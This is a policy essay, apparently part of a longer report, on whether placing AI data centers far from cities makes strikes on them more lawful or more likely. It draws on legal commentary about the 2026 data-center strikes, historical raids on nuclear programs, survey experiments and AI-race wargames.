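Lawyers who wrote about the 2026 strikes mostly recommend keeping military computing away from civilian computing, rather than keeping data centers away from cities. Moffet and Travers compare hosting military systems in civilian data centers to putting a munitions factory in a residential area, and want states to keep military and civilian systems physically separate.

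Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, gives militaries three options. A military could avoid data centers with civilian customers. It could put its work in separate modules, such as the self-contained units that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. If it had to share, it could at least stay out of centers that hold health or banking data. Klonowska and Schmitt credit South Korea's separate defense data center with sparing civilian services when North Korea attacked it in 2017. That was a cyberattack, so the example is better evidence for separating networks than for separating buildings. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, it remains unclear whether the duty to take feasible precautions requires strict physical separation.

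If governments separated military from civilian computing, a remote campus would be useful mainly for the military computing. A purely civilian data center in a suburb would protect ordinary customers better than one in a desert that also does military work.

### How lawyers judged the strikes of 2026

Moffet and Travers of Queen's University Belfast are the most critical of Iran. They call its strikes on Amazon's data centers "likely war crimes", since nothing public indicates that the sites served military AI. They say there is too little information to make the same judgment about the American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran. Even if the Amazon sites did host military systems, they argue, the attacks might still have been indiscriminate, because a missile or drone cannot hit only particular servers in a shared building.

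Klonowska and Schmitt accept that a shared building can be a lawful target, so whether attacking it is lawful depends on proportionality and precautions. They conclude that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the sites or almost certain to use them, but that the public record is too thin to say definitively. They more firmly reject Iran's stated reason, which was to find out how far the sites supported enemy forces, because an attacker has to establish that before it attacks. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also treats military use as the deciding fact, and calls the case for treating a data center as a military objective "a serious one" if the center materially supports targeting or planning.

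Politico published interviews with experts about the Yandex strikes, and other outlets relayed their opinions. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, set out the two tests from Article 52. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, storing military intelligence or running military AI could meet them, but hosting bots or propaganda accounts alone could not. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI went further and called the strikes likely violations. Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes* reports his reason, which is the danger to populations that increasingly rely on digital services, but this does not show what the Yandex sites were doing.

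Ukraine reportedly meant to disrupt military planning and communications. Evidence that Yandex's servers supported either would make Ukraine's case stronger than Iran's, but Ukraine would need separate evidence for Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, because military use of one site doesn't establish military use of the others. At Sasovo, the plant around the data center is a defense supplier and may itself be a military objective. If the plant was the target, the damage to the data center was incidental, and the legal question is whether that damage was excessive.

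### Whether lost services and data count

The proportionality rule covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, but does not mention lost services. Klonowska and Schmitt report broad agreement that mere inconvenience does not count, so an attacker need not count the effect on people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts, unless it led to physical harm such as severe hunger. The law is unsettled on whether a loss of function without physical harm ever counts. If an attacker can foresee that patients will die because a hospital loses its systems or power, those deaths count.

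Deleting data can count as damage to an object only if data is an "object" under the law of war. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that only 11 states had published a view on this. Seven treat data as an object, two do not, and two think the question needs more study. States in the larger group want to protect records such as medical, bank and social security data, while Israel and Denmark limit objects to things that people can see and touch.

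States also disagree about civilian servers in a building that the military uses. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not weigh damage to those servers if it cannot strike one part of the building without hitting the rest. The ICRC thinks the attacker must still weigh that damage.

The table groups the positions in these disputes into a narrow and a broad reading, but a government may take the narrow position on one dispute and the broad position on another.

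| Harm from a missile strike on a data center | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Does distance from a city reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors killed, homes damaged | Counts | Counts | Yes |
| Foreseeable deaths when a hospital loses its systems | Counts | Counts | No |
| Civilian servers destroyed in a shared building | Does not count | Counts | No |
| Civilian records deleted | Does not count | Counts | No |
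| Payments unavailable for a few days | Does not count | Unsettled | No |

On the narrow reading, a strike on an isolated campus with military customers seems to raise few legal problems, because there is little to weigh against the military advantage except deaths among its staff and any foreseeable deaths from lost services. On the broad reading, the records that Amazon's and Yandex's customers permanently lost would count just as heavily if the buildings had been far from any city. Remote siting therefore does the most to make a strike lawful for states that give the least weight to harm from lost services and data.

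Backups matter on both readings. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several copies of military data still offers a definite but small advantage, which justifies less civilian harm. A military that keeps spare copies elsewhere therefore gives the civilians who share its building some legal protection, provided the attacker knows about the copies.

The disputes matter even more for cyberattacks, which come before missiles on MAIM's escalation ladder. Biggio and Kastelic imagine malware that strikes the control system of a power grid supplying two data centers, one military and one civilian. If the operation causes fires, every state would call it an attack, and the full rules would apply. If it only deletes data and stops machines, states that require physical harm would not call it an attack, and under their view the attacker would owe civilians little more than "constant care".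 Of the 24 states that have mentioned the term "attack", six require physical harm and 12 take a broader view.

### Striking an AI project in peacetime

All these rules apply once fighting starts, including to a first strike on a data center. They bind the aggressor and the victim equally. The United Nations Charter governs whether a state may strike in the first place. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against other states, except with Security Council authorization or in self-defense. The Council is unlikely to authorize a strike on an American, Chinese or Russian project, because each of those governments has a veto.

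The UN Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some states and many lawyers read this literally, so they think nobody could lawfully bomb a data center for what it might produce. Others also accept self-defense against an imminent attack, citing an American statement from the 1840s that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming". In 2004 a UN panel endorsed action against imminent threats but said states should take more distant ones to the Security Council. Training a model is not an attack, and a rival would rarely know that the model's owner had decided to attack, so bombing a data center would probably fail the imminence test too.

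On a looser view, a state may act in its last window of opportunity, before it loses the ability to defend itself. This view fits MAIM best, since MAIM's proponents fear a lead that nobody could later reverse. But the attacker would normally still have to show that the other side intended to attack, not merely that it would soon be able to. The view is even harder to apply to a project that might escape its owner's control, because no state would be planning an attack.

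State practice gives preventive strikes little legal support. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor. Israel and the United States claimed self-defense when they struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and many international lawyers rejected the claim. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's program as a model for MAIM. It shows that powerful states sometimes act preventively, but it is a poor legal precedent.

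The UN Charter also prohibits threats of force. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it is unlawful too. A government that followed the advice to spell out its escalation ladder, with missile strikes near the top, might therefore violate the Charter even if it never fired a missile. The law on covert sabotage is less clear because states disagree about when a cyber operation counts as force.

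## Whether fewer expected deaths make an attack more likely

Legal objections have often failed to stop governments that wanted to strike another country's nuclear program. Supporters and critics of remote siting disagree about whether the prospect of killing civilians is a stronger deterrent, and therefore whether attackers would be more willing to strike remote data centers. Nobody has measured this effect for data centers. The nearest evidence comes from strikes on nuclear sites, opinion surveys, tabletop games and the data-center strikes of 2026.

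### Strikes on nuclear sites

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. In the best-known attack, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor about 18 kilometers from Baghdad, on Sunday, 7 June 1981.

Menachem Begin's government said in an official statement that it had picked a Sunday because it expected the 100 to 150 foreign experts at the site to be away. It had also acted before the reactor started up, which it thought was only weeks or months off. It said that bombing a working reactor would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people, and that no Israeli government could have considered it. According to Fuhrmann, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

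If Begin meant what he said, expected civilian deaths affected whether Israel would attack. The statement may be unreliable, because his government was answering worldwide condemnation, he faced an election three weeks later, and some specialists doubted that Baghdad would have been in such danger. He was also speaking of far more people than a conventional strike on a data center would put at risk.

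The fear of fallout also gave Israel a reason to strike before the reactor started. A data center does not become deadlier to bomb when its chips start running, so a rival would not normally feel this pressure. But if the owner were adding a nuclear reactor to the campus, a rival might strike before that reactor started.

Israel bombed a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007, again before it was operating. Syria had chosen the site, in the desert near the Euphrates, to keep the project secret. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the Air Force could do so, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country with no warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback". His intelligence agencies also had little confidence that Syria had a weapons program. The two governments decided differently although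 few bystanders were at risk in either case, and Israel had much more to fear from a Syrian bomb.

Israel did not acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, partly so that Bashar al-Assad would not feel obliged to retaliate, and he did not retaliate. This is consistent with the idea that a strike that kills few people is easier to keep limited, although Israel's silence may have helped as much as the low death toll.

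In June 2025, American forces hit three nuclear sites in Iran, including Fordow, which lies under a mountain near Qom. Iranian officials reported no deaths from these strikes, and Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, said the operation had not targeted Iranian troops or the Iranian people. Iran replied by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving notice, and killed nobody. In the same campaign, the many civilians nearby did not stop Israel from bombing nuclear scientists in their homes in Tehran, which also killed relatives and neighbors.

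The restrained exchange between Iran and the United States also fits what supporters of remote siting expect. But Iran had strong reasons to avoid a war with a much more powerful country, whatever the death toll. The restraint also ended in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders. Iran's retaliation included the strikes on Amazon's data centers.

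### Choosing the day and the method

Civilian risk has more clearly influenced when or how planners attack than whether they attack. In February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs working with the British sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear program. They chose a Sunday sailing because it would have fewer passengers, but the sinking still killed 14 Norwegians.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July that they had asked more than 50 times and that he had approved every request. The rule may still have led commanders to drop or redesign other strikes to avoid needing his approval, and the count of requests would not include those.

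A strike on another great power's data center would need the head of government's approval wherever the building was. Remote siting could still change the advice the leader received, because lawyers and planners would have fewer expected deaths to warn about.

### Strikes that leaders decided against

Governments have also rejected strikes that would probably have killed few people near the target. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared a plan to bomb North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon, but diplomacy ended the crisis. William Perry, then defense secretary, and Ashton Carter, one of his senior officials, wrote in the Washington Post in 2002 that they had been highly confident of destroying the complex without releasing radioactivity into the air. They had also expected that the strike could start a war that would kill thousands of American and tens of thousands of South Korean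 soldiers. The danger to civilians came mainly from retaliation against South Korea, and a more remote reactor would not have reduced that danger.

Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann quotes Indian officials' fear that "the international community would condemn us." He also reports that the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities, with options ranging from Taiwanese saboteurs to tactical nuclear weapons, and held back partly because of the military costs.

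These cases suggest that leaders worry more about a wider war and foreign reactions than about the people living beside the target. But historians can list only the strikes that somebody proposed seriously enough to leave a record. If an adviser quickly dismissed a strike because the target was in the middle of a city, it would not appear. The cases may therefore understate how much nearby civilians restrain an attacker.

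### What predicts an attack

It is hard to separate why leaders made a particular decision from how they explained it, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for statistical patterns instead. They collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, another's nuclear infrastructure. A state was more likely to do either if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies differed widely.

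Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted serious consequences when they thought a nuclear-armed rival would seriously threaten them. If that is right, a government frightened enough to bomb a data center would probably do so whether it expected to kill 20 people or 500, which is an argument for building data centers in remote places.

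The finding can be true even if Bush feared blowback and India feared condemnation, because such fears can change one decision without producing a pattern across many. Leaders may also cite condemnation when their real reason is less flattering, such as doubt that the raid would work.

The result for earlier violent conflict has been checked most thoroughly. Its coefficient is 2.845 and its standard error is 1.006, which puts the estimate about 2.8 standard errors from zero. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a record in a catalogue of replication studies, reports that in 2020 other researchers obtained the same numbers from the original data and code. This confirms the calculations but does not test whether the pattern holds in new cases.

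None of the three predictors measures how many people lived near the target, so the study offers only indirect evidence about remote siting. Wildeford and Delaney expect the risk of nuclear war to deter China from striking an American AI project, and the study cannot show that they are wrong because it covers attacks on states that had no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann notes that some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s and that Moscow seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, but neither attack happened.

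Two other patterns in his chapter bear on AI. First, every non-nuclear state whose program was bombed had a non-democratic government. The usual explanation is that democracies seem less likely to misuse a bomb, but a rival may not extend that trust to a country close to superintelligence, so being a democracy may not protect the United States. Second, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility, which made a single raid worthwhile. A single raid would not be worthwhile against an AI industry spread over dozens of campuses.

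### What voters would accept

Researchers have tested how expected civilian deaths affect support for military action by giving people the same fictional story with different numbers. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), an influential early example by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, respondents read about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. Either would kill about 1,000 civilians, but the conventional strike's chance of success varied between versions.

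In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino varied the number of expected civilian deaths. They described a war started by Iran in which the president could either invade, at a cost of 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. In a 2019 survey, Alida Haworth, Sagan and Valentino asked about a preventive strike on North Korea, which is closer to MAIM. That same year, Robert Johns and Graeme Davies ran four experiments on Western military action in general.

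| Study | Respondents | What the versions changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues, 2013 | American adults | Chance that the conventional strike works: 90, 70 or 45% | Preference for nuclear weapons rose from about 19% to about half |
| Sagan and Valentino, 2017 | American adults | Iranian civilian deaths: 100,000 or 2 million | Preference for the bomb fell from about 56% to 48%, which could be chance |
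| Haworth and colleagues, 2019 | About 3,000 American adults | North Korean deaths: 15,000 or 1.1 million | No significant change |
| Johns and Davies, 2019 | Representative samples in the United States and Britain | Number of foreign civilian deaths | Support was lower whenever deaths were higher; the effect was moderate |

The surveys by Sagan and his colleagues suggest that Americans care a great deal about whether a strike works and surprisingly little about foreign deaths, but Johns and Davies found a consistent aversion to such deaths. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Mashhad experiment in 2020, they found that a strong majority of Americans thought it wrong to target civilians, and that asking about ethics and law affected the answers.

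A likely reason for the difference is what respondents stood to lose. In the Mashhad story, they weighed the lives of foreign civilians against those of 20,000 American soldiers. A public that believed a rival was about to build a superweapon might likewise give little weight to who lived beside the data center, while one that doubted the threat might care much more about the death toll. Remote siting would then encourage strikes most when the evidence was weak, which is the false-alarm case that critics fear.

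The surveys also use much higher death tolls than a conventional strike on a data center would produce. Moving a campus might cut the expected deaths from several hundred to almost none. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that people react strongly to the first few deaths and less and less to each additional one. If he is right, support for a strike could rise sharply as expected deaths approach zero, and a comparison between 100,000 deaths and two million would not show it.

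Approving of an attack in a survey is also different from ordering one, because leaders have secret intelligence, professional advice and personal responsibility for the consequences. Chinese and Russian leaders, whose decisions matter just as much under MAIM, depend less on public approval, and these experiments did not include their citizens.

### What happens in AI-race games

Tabletop exercises let researchers watch people decide whether to attack a rival's AI project. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 plays of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams represent governments and technology companies. The plays ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours. The paper's findings are the three lead facilitators' impressions of recurring patterns, gathered in structured interviews, rather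 than counts of events in the games.

In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet. Players turned to physical attack when a rival country's leading companies neglected safety, if their own government disagreed about the risk or put national security first. China did so more often when two American companies were racing each other. Some teams also used force over Taiwan before the end of the game, and the resulting chip shortages slowed AI but did not stop it.

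Facilitators attribute these attacks to which team was ahead and how carelessly it was racing. Teams are scored on soft, hard and cyber power, so players have little reason to think about who lives near a particular data center. Some conflicts also broke out in the final minutes, after hurried agreements collapsed. By then, players know they will not have to live through the war they start, so the games probably exaggerate the willingness to attack.

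In other exercises Abecassis describes, sabotage and even missiles slowed AI projects but did not stop them. A government that expected only a delay might not think a strike worth the risk, even if it killed nobody. Abecassis also asks why the United States and China have not already gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. Until they do, researchers have no baseline rate of attack for measuring the effect of location.

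RAND's game Breakwater is more directly about preventive attack. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), it explores when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about AI timelines affect their tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, and none of the game's stated questions concerns civilian deaths.

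In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, participants advised on how the United States should respond to a crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response. This supports Fuhrmann and Kreps's view that fear of the rival drives attacks.

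RAND ran the Societal Warfare games seven times between June 2025 and April 2026 as part of its *Infinite Potential* series. In the games, China escalates from propaganda to physical attacks on American AI infrastructure. The designers wrote that escalation into the scenario, and the players decided only how the United States should respond, so the attacks are not a finding about what China would do.

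Formal models have a similar limit. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both cooperated. The model predicts mutual sabotage because of the payoffs chosen for it, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. If sabotage is already each side's best choice in every case, making it less deadly would not change the prediction. Civilian deaths could change it only if the payoffs from attacking and holding back were close.

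### Where attackers struck in 2026

In 2026, attackers hit data centers in Kyiv and the crowded Gulf states as well as in the small town of Sasovo. The Modern War Institute reports that an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai a month after the Amazon strikes, and that Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets. The risk to people living nearby evidently did not deter any of these attackers.

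Their aims help explain why. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's offensives in 2026 had failed and that Moscow was looking for new ways to pressure Ukraine. Russia's strikes on data centers were part of a wider campaign to damage Ukraine's economy and make civilian life harder. An attacker with that aim has little reason to prefer an isolated target. Ukraine wanted to retaliate and to weaken Russia's ability to fight.

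Whether Ukraine's choice of Russian sites looks random depends on what counts as the Moscow region. Serhiy Petrenko, who used to run Yandex in Ukraine, estimated that about 80 percent of Russia's data centers are in Moscow and the surrounding region. None of the five sites that the Kyiv Independent lists for October was in Moscow or Moscow Oblast. If Petrenko meant only those two places, the chance of this happening with randomly chosen sites would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If he also meant neighboring provinces such as Kaluga, Vladimir and Ryazan, three of the five sites were in the region, close to the four that a random choice would give on average.

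Yandex's site on the edge of Moscow was apparently spared, but this is also weak evidence, even leaving air defenses aside. An attacker choosing three of the company's four Russian data centers at random would miss that one a quarter of the time.

Russia and Ukraine may have shown some restraint about attacking data centers before the autumn. A Russian pro-war blogger who writes as Art Jockey said that both countries had treated data centers as an informal red line, and that Vladimir Putin had freed Ukraine from it by attacking first. This is one pseudonymous writer's claim, and it does not fit Lupa.cz's account, in which Russia's campaign began a year earlier.

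Even if the red line existed, it is weak evidence that neighbors protect a data center. The two countries attacked each other's power plants and refineries throughout, and the supposed rule covered data centers in towns and cities alike. Fear of retaliation in kind explains the restraint better, especially since it reportedly ended when one side broke the rule. For governments under MAIM, a similar understanding might protect data centers more than either remote sites or nearby civilians would, for as long as it lasted.

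Remoteness may also lead an attacker to try to capture a site instead of destroying it. The Modern War Institute notes that developers in Taiwan are building data centers in the south, away from densely populated Taipei. China might try to seize them intact in an invasion. A ground battle over a campus would endanger people nearby for much longer than a missile strike would.

All of these strikes took place in wars that had already begun. A state that struck a rival's data center in peacetime would be starting the fighting, and could lose far more by misjudging the response. It might also care more about appearing restrained, in which case a site with few neighbors would be a more attractive target than such sites were to Russia or Iran.

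### What would settle the question

There are too few historical cases to measure whether fewer expected deaths make an attack more likely. To detect an increase in the chance of a strike from 1 percent to 1.2 percent, the break-even point in the least favorable row of the earlier example, researchers using the usual statistical standards would need about 43,000 comparable crises over remote sites and as many over sites near cities. Since 1941, there have been a few dozen attacks on nuclear programs or serious plans for them.

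Israeli cabinet papers on Osirak and American planning papers for the 2025 strikes on Iran might show whether officials discussed bystanders before deciding to attack, or only when they chose the day and wrote the public statement. Records of proposals that planners rejected early would be more valuable, because the published cases leave out such proposals, but much of this material is secret.

Survey researchers could replace the cities and nuclear weapons in their scenarios with a conventional strike on a data center. They could set the expected deaths at zero, 50, 500 or 5,000 while keeping the chance of success and the risk of retaliation the same. Other versions could vary how sure the intelligence agencies are, to test whether low casualties matter most when the evidence is weak. Military officers and former officials would be better respondents than the general public, and a study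 would need some from outside the United States and Britain.

Games could test behavior as well as opinion. The organizers would give every team the same rules and intelligence, but put the rival's campus in a suburb in half the games and in a desert in the other half. If teams attacked the suburban campus in 20 percent of games and the desert one in 40 percent, about 80 games of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference. At the pace of Intelligence Rising, those 160 games would take more than 700 hours, which is time-consuming but possible.

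Detecting a smaller difference would take many more games, so even this test could miss an effect large enough to cancel the benefit of remote siting. In the same experiment, organizers could also vary the risk of a wider war and test the supporters' main claim by checking whether players who strike the desert campus face milder retaliation from the other team.
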